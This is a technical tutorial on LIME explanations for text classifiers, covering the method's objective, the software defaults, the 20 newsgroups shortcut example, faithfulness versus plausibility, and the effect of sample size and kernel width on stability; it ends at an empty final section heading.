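# LIME explanations of text classifiers and what they show about a model's reasons

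## Why a correct prediction is not enough

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), a method for finding out which words in a text led a classifier to a particular answer. LIME deletes words from the text at random, records how the classifier's output changes, and fits a simple model that gives each word a weight based on those changes. People use the weights to judge whether a classifier gets its answers for good reasons.

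### What a text classifier does

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels. A sentiment classifier, for example, might give a film review 0.93 for positive (favourable) and 0.07 for negative (unfavourable). Its prediction is the label with the higher probability. Companies run such programs on customer feedback and social media posts. *Improving the Explainability of Neural Sentiment Classifiers via Data Augmentation* (Chen and Ji, 2019) mentions their use for market research and brand monitoring in the finance industry.

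Developers train a text classifier on texts that people have already labelled, instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the labels as closely as possible. The developers keep some labelled texts out of training and test the finished classifier on them. The share it labels correctly, called held-out accuracy, is the usual evidence that a classifier works.

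Work on sentiment often uses three sets of labelled film reviews. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, has 9,613 sentences from film reviews, about 19 words each and none neutral. MR has 10,662 one-sentence reviews, each positive or negative. IMDB has 50,000 full reviews that average 268 words.

Many sentiment classifiers are neural networks. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, describes one simple enough to follow step by step. First, every word gives way to a word vector, a list of 300 numbers that an earlier program had computed from 100 billion words of Google News. Words that turn up in similar surroundings get similar vectors, which is not quite the same as having similar meanings: the nearest neighbour of "bad" in these vectors is "good". (Once Kim let training on SST-2 adjust the vectors, the nearest neighbours became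 "terrible", "horrible" and "lousy".)

Next comes the convolution. A filter slides along the sentence, a few words at a time, and computes one number for each window of *h* words:

c_i = f(w · x_{i:i+h−1} + b)

Here x is the word vectors of the window joined end to end, w is the filter's weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple non-linear function. The model keeps only the largest number that each filter produces across the sentence. Kim used 300 filters, 100 each for windows of three, four and five words, so a review of any length becomes 300 numbers. A final layer turns these into probabilities for the labels.

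Other networks differ mostly in what happens between the input and the final layer. A recurrent network, such as the LSTM (long short-term memory) that Chen and Ji use alongside Kim's design, processes the review word by word, updating a list of numbers at each step, and passes the list to the final layer after the last word. A transformer, such as BERT, repeatedly recomputes each word's vector using the vectors of all the other words. To turn BERT into a classifier, developers attach a final layer to the vector of a special marker at the start of the text and train the whole network on labelled examples.

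Small models of this kind are still useful alongside large language models. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared them with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which is still the newest model. On SST-2, the best small model and the best prompted model both scored 94.4 on a metric close to accuracy. On IMDB, the prompted models led by 96.5 to 94.8, but classifying a million reviews cost at least $843 with them and at most $33 with the small models. The small models also return the proper probabilities that LIME works from, which commercial interfaces to large models often don't provide.

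Anyone with a copy of such a network can read every parameter, but that doesn't help much. The filters in Kim's network hold about 360,000 weights, and each one multiplies a single unnamed coordinate of a word vector. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, contrast this with a decision tree, where every node is a rule that a person can read. They also point out that a network can encode information that plays no part in its answers. A translation model, for example, may encode the grammar of a sentence without using it to translate. So finding a part of a sentiment network that responds to praise would not, by itself, show that the praise decided the label. LIME ignores the parameters and uses only the input texts and the output probabilities.

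### The newsgroup classifier

A classifier's reasons can matter even when it is right about 94 out of 100 texts outside its training data. Ribeiro and colleagues give a clear example. They trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts came from 20 newsgroups, a collection of around 18,000 messages from internet discussion groups on 20 topics, which the software library scikit-learn offers as practice data. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older type than the neural networks above, and it worked from the individual words in each post.

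The classifier got 94.0% of the held-out posts right. When Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on one post, the words with large weights included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. They look like parts of message headers, the technical lines at the top of a post, and scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset* notes that headers such as NNTP-Posting-Host are more common in some groups than in others. In the training data, "Posting" appears in 22% of the posts, and 99% of those posts are from the atheism side, so a classifier could label nearly all of them correctly from that word alone.

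The classifier had picked up a real regularity, but it was in the headers and had no connection to what atheists write about. Testing on held-out posts could not reveal this, because they came from the same newsgroups and carried the same headers. So Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages for each class, from a web directory and hand-made lists, and tested the classifier on those. They also tested a "cleaned" version, trained after someone had removed many of the suspect words by hand.

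| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

With equal numbers of pages on each side, random guessing would score 50%, so the original classifier was of very little use outside the newsgroups. Anyone who chose between the original and cleaned classifiers by held-out accuracy would pick the wrong one. The cleaned version still loses almost 20 points on web pages. Some of that loss may come from leftover clues of the same sort (without headers, the classifier relied on the names of frequent posters), and some may come from differences in how web pages and newsgroup posts are written.

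LIME's explanation of a single post pointed to a possible problem. The count in the training data explained the problem, and the test on web pages measured how much it reduced the classifier's accuracy. A person also had to recognize that "Host" is not a religious word in this setting, which LIME cannot determine.

Ribeiro and colleagues' shorter demonstration paper uses the same case to illustrate two general ways held-out accuracy can mislead. In data leakage, the training and test data contain a clue that will be missing in real use. In dataset shift, the texts in real use differ from the training texts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real bearing on it.

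Shortcuts are still a problem ten years later. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) deliberately added shortcuts to the data. In one set-up, they inserted a token that agreed with the correct label 70% of the time in one half of the training data and 90% in the other, then reversed the link in the test data. They compared ordinary training with a method that penalises clues whose link to the label varies between sources of data. Across three datasets and three kinds of shortcut, the second method did better in all nine comparisons on the reversed test data, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. It did worse in all nine on data that resembled the training texts, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. The newsgroup example showed the same pattern, although a complete reversal is a harsher test than most classifiers will ever meet.

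A suspicious pattern in the data doesn't prove that a given model uses it. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested ten such patterns from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They rewrote examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same, then checked whether the prediction changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa, a closely related model, on six. Neither model relied on the pairing of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern is strongly associated with contradiction in the data. Counting words in the training set would have wrongly suggested that the models used it, which is a good reason to examine the model itself.

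### Two classifiers and one film review

"Posting" was easy to spot because it was so out of place. Sentiment classifiers produce less clear cases, and Chen and Ji open with one. A reviewer calls a film "a truly moving experience" and a perfect example of how art can "help heal, clarify, and comfort". Two neural classifiers correctly label the review positive. LIME's top three words are "a", "moving" and "can" for the first classifier, and "perfect", "comfort" and "truly" for the second. Chen and Ji say that this difference leads people to trust the second prediction more.

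As a description of readers that is surely right. Whether the readers *should* trust it more is harder to say.

The first list is less bad than it looks, because "moving" is praise in this sentence, even though it earns no credit under the word list that Chen and Ji use for scoring. The odd entries are "a" and "can". The classifier may rely on them because favourable reviews in its training data happened to contain them more often, or LIME's random deletions may have given a poor estimate. It is also possible that "moving" has nearly all the weight and the other two words appear only because the list has three places to fill. A list of keywords without their weights looks the same in all of these cases.

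The second list also deserves some suspicion. "Perfect" is hard to object to, but "truly" strengthens whatever follows it, so a reviewer can just as easily write "truly awful." More importantly, a sensible-looking list can be as wrong about the classifier as a strange one. Accuracy doesn't show which list is right. On SST-2, Chen and Ji's ordinary convolutional classifier and a version they retrained to attend to sentiment words both score 85%.

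The two lists are evidence only that the two classifiers respond differently when words are removed from this one sentence, unless the difference is noise from LIME's sampling.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and soundness

The film review is confusing because it raises three questions at once: whether the explanation accurately describes the model, whether it looks right to a person, and whether the reasons it gives are good.

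*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's prediction depends on, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since the judge has no reason to doubt it. Lyu and colleagues cite work in which misleading explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender and led people to think the model was harmless.

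Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need it. Showing that explanations help people do their jobs better doesn't establish faithfulness either. Suppose a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the predictions that come with highlighted content words, and they would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model made its predictions.

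Some recent work still confuses faithfulness with plausibility. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a variant of LIME in which a language model fills the gaps left by deleted words. The paper scores the variant by how well its weights agree with the words that human annotators marked as important, and describes the gains as better "fidelity". By Jacovi and Goldberg's definitions, agreement with annotators measures plausibility. If a classifier relied on "a" and "can", a perfectly faithful explanation would score badly. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) keeps the terms separate and tests faithfulness by masking the words that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves.

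Faithfulness is a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the model and so always loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. A method might be faithful enough for the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

A sound reason is a feature of the text that bears on the correct label and would still do so in new data. Judging whether a reason is sound requires knowledge of the task and, ideally, new data such as the religious web pages. An actor's name in a review is a less clear case. It may be evidence of the film's quality, but a classifier that relies on it will make mistakes when the actor makes a bad film. Grunenwald and colleagues also tested actors' names and found that their method needs careful tuning when a clue has some meaning of its own.

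The newsgroup explanation was implausible and gave unsound reasons, but it was useful because it seems to have been faithful. If LIME had returned "God" and "Bible" for that classifier, the list would have looked much better and the fault would have stayed hidden. Faithfulness matters for the film review too. The word "perfect" is a sound reason to call a film good, but that counts in the second classifier's favour only if its prediction depends on the word.

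## Building the explanation of one prediction

One can test whether a prediction depends on the word "perfect" by deleting the word and running the classifier again. The simplest approach is to delete one word at a time, but this can miss a word's effect when another word has a similar effect. If a review contains both "perfect" and "superb", the classifier's confidence may barely drop when only one of them is deleted. LIME therefore deletes random combinations of words, thousands of times, and estimates each word's contribution from all the results.

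*LIME*, an April 2016 blog post from the University of Washington, uses the example sentence "I hate this movie". LIME runs the classifier on shortened versions such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I movie". If the probability of a negative label stays high whenever "hate" is present and drops whenever it is missing, LIME gives "hate" a large weight and the other words weights near zero.

### Masks and perturbed texts

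LIME starts by listing the distinct words in the text. The text "a perfect film with a perfect ending" has seven words but only five distinct ones: "a", "perfect", "film", "with" and "ending". A mask is a list with a 1 or a 0 for each distinct word, where 1 keeps the word and 0 deletes every occurrence of it. The original text has the mask 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the mask 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 gives "a film with a ending". A shortened copy like this is called a perturbed text.

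A text with five distinct words has only 32 possible masks, so LIME could try them all. A review with 19 distinct words has 524,288, which is why LIME tries a random sample of them.

The classifier processes each perturbed text as it would any other, and LIME needs only the mask and the resulting probability. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents this as a practical advantage, because the explanation can be in words even when the model uses features people can't read, and a developer can swap one classifier for another without changing the form of the explanations.

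For every perturbed text, LIME stores three things:

- the mask
- the classifier's probability for the label that LIME is explaining
- a closeness weight, which is higher when the perturbed text has lost fewer words

LIME then picks a small number of words and fits the surrogate, a linear formula that predicts the classifier's probability from the mask. The surrogate's coefficients are the word weights that people read. These differ from the closeness weights, which determine how much each perturbed text counts in the fit. If there are more than two labels, LIME fits a separate surrogate for each label it explains.

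The time needed to build an explanation depends on the speed of the classifier and the number of perturbed texts, not on the size of the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (1,000 in this case), in under three seconds on a laptop with 5,000 perturbed texts. Explaining a prediction from a prompted large language model can be expensive. At the prices that Valdes Gonzalez found for IMDB, classifying 5,000 full-length reviews costs at least $4.20. Perturbed texts are about half as long on average, so one explanation might cost somewhat less, but that is still a lot for explaining one prediction.

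### The objective

The 2016 paper defines the explanation of a text x as the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin_{g ∈ G} [ L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the classifier, and f(x) is the probability it gives the label in question. G is the set of surrogates LIME can choose from, and g is one of them. The function π_x weights each perturbed text by its closeness to x. L is g's error in approximating f on texts close to x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for g's complexity. "Argmin" means that LIME chooses the g with the smallest sum of L and Ω(g), and the explanation ξ(x) is that g.

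This general form allows many kinds of surrogate, including decision trees. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use linear ones:

g(z′) = w_g · z′

The mask of a perturbed text z is z′, and w_g is the list of word weights. Multiplying them together adds up the weights of the words that the mask keeps. The error is then a weighted sum of squares over all the perturbed texts:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

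For each perturbed text, LIME takes the gap between the classifier's probability and the surrogate's estimate, squares it and multiplies it by the closeness weight. A surrogate can therefore be quite wrong about texts that have lost nearly everything, at little cost, as long as it is accurate about texts that resemble the original. The closeness weight comes from an exponential kernel, a function that falls smoothly from 1 towards 0 as distance grows:

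π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is a distance measure, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance for text. The kernel width σ sets how quickly a perturbed text's influence falls with its distance from the original.

The penalty Ω(g) is zero if the surrogate uses at most K words and infinite if it uses more, so K is a strict limit. Ribeiro and colleagues' companion paper also allows a softer version in which each extra word increases the penalty. Both versions are meant to keep the explanation short enough to read, but the right length depends on the reader. The companion paper mentions one case in which 41 rules were overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050.

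A strict limit on the number of words makes the problem hard to solve exactly. Choosing the best 10 words out of 100 would mean comparing about 17 trillion sets. Ribeiro and colleagues approximate the answer with a procedure called K-Lasso. The lasso is a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. K-Lasso relaxes this penalty step by step until K words have entered the formula, then fits the weights of those words by ordinary least squares, which has no penalty.

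Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in this set-up. One is that the words in the mask may be unable to express what the classifier does. Their example is an image model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding patches of the picture would never reveal that the overall tint was responsible. Punctuation could cause the same problem in text. LIME's software deletes words but leaves punctuation in place, so its explanation of a sentiment classifier that relied on exclamation marks would omit them.

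The other weakness is that the classifier may be strongly non-linear even close to the original text, in which case no linear surrogate is faithful. LIME can detect some of these cases by measuring how well the surrogate reproduces the classifier's outputs on the perturbed texts.

### What the software does by default

Most people encounter LIME through Ribeiro's software package. Its text explainer fills in the details that the objective leaves open, and its defaults matter because many users never change them.

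The package splits the text at every run of characters that are not letters, digits or underscores. It distinguishes capitals from lowercase, so "A" at the start of a review and "a" in the middle count as different words. An apostrophe splits a word, so "don't" becomes "don" and "t". Deleting a word leaves the surrounding spaces and punctuation in place.

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe the sampling step in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. For each perturbed text, the software draws a number s from 1 to d, the number of distinct words in the text, with each value equally likely. It then picks s of the distinct words at random and deletes every occurrence of them, so a word that appears ten times counts as one deletion. The LIME source code puts the original text first and adds 4,999 randomly perturbed ones, for a total of 5,000.

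The software then chooses which words to show. According to the LIME documentation, the default is ten, and the method depends on how many words the user asks for. For six or fewer, the software uses forward selection, which finds the single word that best predicts the classifier's output, then the word that helps most in combination with the first, and so on. For more than six, it fits a surrogate to all the words at once and keeps those with the largest weights, positive or negative. The lasso is still available as an option.

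Finally, the software uses ridge regression to refit the surrogate with only the chosen words. Ridge regression penalizes the squared size of the weights, which pulls them slightly towards zero. According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.Ridge*, the penalty makes the estimates vary less.

The software therefore departs from the 2016 paper in several places:

| Step | 2016 paper | Default software for text |
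|---|---|---|
| Distance | Cosine distance between texts | Cosine distance between masks, times 100 |
| Kernel | exp(−D²/σ²) | Square root of that, with σ = 25 |
| Choice of words | Lasso | Forward selection up to six words, largest weights above six |
| Final fit | Least squares | Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 |
| Constant term | None in the formula | An intercept |

Some of these differences only change the scale of the width. Because of the square root, a width of 25 in the software has the same effect as a width of about 35 in the paper's formula. The software also multiplies distances by 100, so this is about 0.35 on the ordinary scale of cosine distance. Someone who implemented the paper's formula with σ = 25 but didn't rescale the distance would give every perturbed text nearly the same closeness weight.

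The intercept matters more. Without one, the surrogate would have to predict a probability of zero for a text with no words left, but most classifiers return some other value. The intercept gives the surrogate a starting value that the word weights raise or lower.

Other packages use the name LIME with different settings. Interpreto draws 100 perturbed texts by default, with a perturbation probability of 0.5, and explains the classifier's raw scores (logits) instead of its probabilities. ferret runs Ribeiro's text explainer with up to 5,000 samples and, by default, masks tokens instead of deleting them. Readers therefore need to know which package an experiment used to tell what "LIME with default settings" means.

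### How local the explanation is

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for general readers by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), illustrates what "local" means with a model that diagnoses flu. An explanation that lists a patient's symptoms may describe the model accurately for similar patients and badly for everyone else. With text, the question is how closely a perturbed version must resemble the original to count toward the explanation.

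The default settings give an exact answer. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers. The original mask has d ones, and the mask of a text that has lost s words has d − s ones, so the cosine is

(d − s) / (√d · √(d − s)) = √(1 − s/d)

Multiplying the distance by 100 and putting it into the software's kernel with a width of 25 gives the closeness weight:

exp(−(100(1 − √(1 − s/d)))² / (2 · 25²)) = exp(−8(1 − √(1 − s/d))²)

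The table below gives the values for a text with ten distinct words. The last column gives the share of the total closeness weight from perturbed texts with that many deletions.

| Words deleted (of 10) | Closeness weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 22% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 11% |
| 7 | 0.19 | 4% |
| 9 | 0.02 | 0.5% |

The weights fall slowly at first as more words are removed. A text missing three out of ten words still counts about four fifths as much as the original, and one missing half its words counts half as much.

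The software is also equally likely to remove any number of words from 1 to 10, so the average perturbed text has lost 5.5 of its ten words. Weighting by the kernel reduces the average loss to about a third, but texts that have lost at least half their words still carry roughly a quarter of the total weight. Many of these texts are no longer sentences, and they probably resemble nothing in the training data of a classifier trained on whole reviews.

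The original text has very little influence, since it appears once among the 5,000 and supplies about 0.04% of the total weight in this example. The surrogate need not agree with the classifier on the text it is supposed to explain, but the software returns the surrogate's estimate for that text, so a user can compare it with the classifier's output.

In longer reviews, the software rarely deletes just one word. If a review has 150 distinct words, only about 33 of the 5,000 perturbed texts will be missing exactly one, so most words are never deleted alone. Their weights come almost entirely from texts that are missing many other words too.

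Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the closeness weight depends only on the number of deletions. Deleting "perfect" from a review and deleting "a" therefore give texts that count as equally close to the original, although a reader would say that deleting "perfect" changes the review far more. A user can make LIME's neighbourhood narrower or wider by changing the kernel width, which can also change the word weights.

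### A two-word example

Fitting a surrogate by hand takes only a few lines if the text has two words. Suppose that a text consists of "perfect" and "a", and that an imaginary sentiment classifier returns these probabilities for the positive label:

| Words present | Mask (perfect, a) | Probability of positive |
|---|---|---|
| "perfect" and "a" | 1, 1 | 0.95 |
| "perfect" | 1, 0 | 0.93 |
| "a" | 0, 1 | 0.52 |
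| neither | 0, 0 | 0.50 |

For simplicity, let all four masks have the same closeness weight and leave out the ridge penalty. The surrogate has the form

g = intercept + w_perfect · (1 if "perfect" is present) + w_a · (1 if "a" is present)

When every combination appears equally often, the least-squares weight of a word is the average probability with the word minus the average probability without it. For "perfect", that is

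(0.95 + 0.93)/2 − (0.52 + 0.50)/2 = 0.94 − 0.51 = 0.43

and for "a" it is

(0.95 + 0.52)/2 − (0.93 + 0.50)/2 = 0.735 − 0.715 = 0.02

The intercept is 0.50, the value with neither word present. Adding the word weights to the intercept gives 0.50 + 0.43 + 0.02 = 0.95 for the full text, 0.93 for "perfect" alone and 0.52 for "a" alone. The surrogate matches the classifier in all four cases, so the weighted error L is zero.

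The fit is exact because each word has the same effect whether or not the other is there. "Perfect" adds 0.43 with or without "a". When the fit is exact, the closeness weights don't matter either, because there are no errors for the kernel to weight.

With only these four rows, the software's default ridge penalty would halve the weights, to 0.215 and 0.01. With 5,000 rows, 1,250 of each kind, it only reduces the weight of "perfect" from 0.43 to 0.4297. Mardaoui and Garreau treat the penalty as zero in their analysis because 5,000 samples far outnumber the few dozen distinct words in the documents they study. Cutting the number of samples to save money increases the penalty's effect.

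### Reading a word weight

The weight of 0.43 means that, according to the surrogate, having "perfect" in the text raises the probability of the positive label by 43 percentage points compared with deleting it. The weight isn't the probability that the word is positive, because weights can be negative, and it isn't the word's share of the prediction, because the weights of the words in a text don't have to add up to 1.

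A positive weight counts in favour of the label LIME is explaining, and a negative weight counts against it. With two labels, explaining the other one reverses every sign, so "perfect" would get −0.43 and "a" −0.02 for the negative label. A negative weight therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a word is unfavourable. In the software's display for the newsgroup posts, words that point to Christianity get positive weights and words that point to atheism get negative ones. Readers need to know this to interpret the weight of "Host".

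Because the surrogate is a sum, a reader can find what it predicts for a shorter text by subtracting the contributions of the removed words. A University of Washington post gives an example with a random forest trained on newsgroup messages. The forest gives one message a 0.57 probability of atheism, to which the header words "Host" and "NNTP" contribute 0.14 and 0.12. Without those two words, the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the post reports that the forest's actual output is close to this. Removing them therefore changes the prediction from atheism to Christianity.

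The subtraction works well when the words act independently, as they nearly do there. It can go badly wrong when they overlap. Suppose that a text contains "perfect" and "superb", and that either is enough to convince the classifier: it returns 0.95 with both words, 0.93 with either one alone, and 0.50 with neither. Weighting the four masks equally again, each word gets

(0.95 + 0.93)/2 − (0.93 + 0.50)/2 = 0.225

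and the intercept is 0.6025. A reader who subtracted 0.225 from 0.95 would expect the probability to fall to 0.725 without "superb", but it only falls to 0.93. The weight is an average of two quite different effects, 0.02 when the other word is present and 0.43 when it is missing. For the full text, the surrogate gives 0.6025 + 0.225 + 0.225 = 1.0525, which is impossible as a probability. Nothing in a linear formula keeps its output below 1.

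Averaging lets LIME correctly show that both words contribute, whereas deleting either word alone would have suggested that neither matters much. But because of the averaging, a word's weight no longer measures the effect of removing only that word from the original text.

A low R² is one warning sign. R² is the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the surrogate reproduces, and it is 1 in the first example and 0.71 in the second. The software calculates R² for every explanation, using the closeness weights, but its standard display shows only the classifier's probabilities, a bar chart of the word weights and the text with the chosen words highlighted, so users have to look up R² themselves.

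When the surrogate includes every word, its intercept estimates the classifier's output for an empty text, which may be far from 0.50 if the classifier leans towards one label. When the surrogate includes only ten words out of a hundred, the intercept also absorbs much of the average effect of the other ninety. Some of their effect may also shift to the weights of the ten included words, because the number of words removed varies between the perturbed texts, so words tend to be present or absent together. A word missing from the list may still affect the prediction, since the list is limited to K words.

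The highlighting can also mislead. The software shades each word relative to the largest weight in the explanation, so the top word always appears in full colour. A word with a weight of 0.43 and a word with a weight of 0.03 get the same shade if each is the strongest in its own text. The bar chart shows the actual weights.

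## Choosing the settings and checking stability

Two runs of LIME on the same text and classifier usually give somewhat different word weights, because each run deletes different random sets of words. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on individual newsgroup posts to see how much the top words varied. Every run returned "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" for one post from the electronics and encryption groups, but the top words changed from run to run for a post from the Christianity and atheism groups.

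Repeating a run tests only how precise LIME's estimate is, so a stable list can still point to a problem with the classifier. Zhang and colleagues consider the three encryption words relevant, but "Sternlight" looks like a surname and Netcom was an internet provider, so the classifier may have learned who was posting and from where.

### The number of samples

The random error in the estimate shrinks only with the square root of the number of perturbed texts, so halving it takes four times as many calls to the classifier.

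Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how the number of samples affects LIME's explanations on three datasets: IMDB reviews, descriptions of symptoms with 21 possible diagnoses, and short texts labelled for gender bias. They explained predictions from BERT and two related models using 1,000 to 7,000 samples, and compared each explanation with one made from the default 5,000. They used the version of LIME in the eli5 package rather than Ribeiro's own.

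| Dataset | Average length in tokens | Mean similarity to the 5,000-sample explanation | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender bias | 11 | 82.0% | 75.5% |
| Symptoms | 29 | 84.0% | 72.9% |
| IMDB | 230 | 71.5% | 67.3% |

The similarity measure is rank-biased overlap (RBO), which compares two ranked lists and counts the top places most. At each depth d, it takes A_d, the share of words that the two top-d lists have in common, and averages these shares with weights that shrink as d grows:

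RBO = (1 − p) · Σ p^{d−1} · A_d

The sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and p, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. For IMDB, Burger and colleagues set p to 0.75, which puts about 90% of the total weight on the top five words. If two lists differ only by a swap of the first and second words, they disagree only at depth 1, so the RBO is 0.75. If the third and fourth words are swapped instead, A_3 is 2/3 and the RBO is 0.95.

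A mean similarity of 71.5% on IMDB is therefore slightly more disagreement than swapping the top two words would cause. It doesn't mean that LIME replaced almost 30% of the words. The scores for the three datasets are also hard to compare, because Burger and colleagues used a smaller p for shorter texts. With the p of 0.32 they used for the gender-bias texts, swapping the top two words would reduce the similarity to 32%.

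Some of the disagreement would have appeared even with the same number of samples. When Burger and colleagues repeated the run on IMDB with 4,500 samples each time, 82% to 83% of the top five words stayed in the top five, depending on the classifier. For the symptom texts, with 2,500 samples, 76% to 88% of the top three words stayed in the top three.

They chose those counts, and 1,500 for the gender-bias texts, because the explanations had mostly stopped changing at those sizes. On IMDB, small changes in the count made a large difference below about 4,000 samples. They didn't test more than 7,000, so it's unclear how much a much larger sample would help with long reviews.

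Theory also indicates that longer texts and narrower kernels need more samples, but it does not give a usable sample size. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the word weights settle on fixed values as the sample grows. The sample size that guarantees precision in their proof rises with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling that number multiplies the sample size by 512. It also contains the factor e^{10/ν²}, where ν is the software's kernel width divided by 100. At the default width, this factor is about 3 × 10^69. In practice, a few thousand samples are often enough.

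The random seed is the number that determines which random deletions the software makes. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) recommends a fixed seed or a deterministic sampling method for consistency. A fixed seed lets other people reproduce a result exactly, but it also reproduces the random error, so it is no substitute for a larger sample.

### The kernel width

The kernel width decides which perturbed texts the surrogate has to match. For a text with ten distinct words, the software's formula gives these values:

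| Kernel width | Closeness weight of a text missing half its words | Share of total weight from texts missing one to three words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 95% |
| 25 (default) | 0.50 | 60% |
| 50 | 0.84 | 41% |

At a kernel width of 10, the word weights describe how the classifier behaves when nearly all of the text is still there, while at 50 they depend heavily on its predictions for fragments of the text.

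Changing the kernel width can reverse an explanation. Mardaoui and Garreau kept the classifier and the text fixed, varied the width, and plotted the weight of the word "came". The weight was negative at a width of about 10 and positive above 20, so a user with the default settings would see "came" as evidence for the label, and a user with a width of about 10 would see it as evidence against the label.

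A reversal like this needn't be an error. Suppose that deleting a word from an almost complete review raises the probability by 0.03, but deleting it from a review that has already lost half its words lowers it by 0.05. The word then has a negative effect in nearly complete texts and a positive effect in heavily cut ones. LIME averages the two effects, and the kernel width determines which counts for more.

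Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and one seems hard to find. In ordinary statistics, an analyst can try several settings and keep the one that best predicts new data. Here the kernel also weights the errors used to measure the fit, so each width is scored against a different target. A very narrow kernel may fit well simply because the classifier's output changes little among nearly identical texts, and it leaves fewer useful samples. *OptiLIME* (2020) treats the choice as a trade-off between a stable explanation and a close fit to the classifier, but the user must still decide how much of one to give up for the other.

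Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) write in *BayLIME* that the best available strategy is to try different kernels and see whether the explanations make sense, though they admit that this invites bias. The strategy is particularly bad for judging a classifier's reasons, because a user who keeps adjusting the kernel width until "perfect" ranks first has selected for plausibility and may have hidden a fault that the explanation could have revealed. It is safer to choose a range of widths beforehand and report all the results.

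### The number of words shown

A longer list includes words with smaller weights, and random error can easily change their order. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) demonstrate this with a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They ran LIME 20 times on one case, with 1,000 samples each time, and compared the runs using the Jaccard index, the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across the two.

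| Length of list | Average Jaccard index between runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.59 |

The same two measurements always ranked in the top two, though their order varied, and the third was always the same. The fourth and fifth kept changing. A list of the top three would be reliable here, but a list of five would include some measurements by chance.

The right number of words to list depends on the text, so it makes sense to look for a gap in the weights. If the third word has a weight of 0.12 and the fourth 0.03, a list of three is reasonable. If their weights are 0.05 and 0.049, the third word's rank above the fourth means very little.

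The number of words requested for the explanation also affects how the software selects them, which can change their weights. A user can avoid this by requesting as many words as the text contains and reading only the top few.

### Deletion, placeholders and repeated words

A word's weight measures its effect relative to whatever replaces it. Tan, Tian and Li (2023) found in *GLIME* that the explanation of an image changes with what replaces the hidden patches, such as black, a blurred copy or the patch's average colour. With text, there is a similar choice between deleting a word and replacing it with a placeholder.

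Deleting words suits a classifier that only counts words, because the shortened text is the same input it would get if the writer had left those words out. For a classifier that uses word order, deletion also brings the neighbouring words together and shifts everything after them. Replacing words with a placeholder keeps the other words where they were, but the classifier may treat the placeholder as evidence for a label, which would affect every word weight. Running the classifier on a text made entirely of placeholders, and on an empty text, gives some idea of how large this effect is. The choice between deletion and a placeholder also affects how well LIME finds planted shortcuts. Mihaila and colleagues avoid both options by filling the gaps with fluent wording.

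The user must also decide whether a word that occurs several times is one feature or several. Treating it as one shows what the classifier loses when every occurrence is removed. This is the natural choice for a classifier that counts words, and it produces fewer features. Treating each position separately can show that "good" matters in the first sentence and not in the last. But an average IMDB review then has about 230 features, so LIME needs more samples. Two occurrences of "good" may also substitute for each other, as "perfect" and "superb" did earlier, and then neither weight shows how much the classifier depends on the word.

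Ribeiro's package also replaces words with a placeholder instead of deleting them when the user switches to word positions, so comparing the two modes means changing two things at once.

### Probability or raw score

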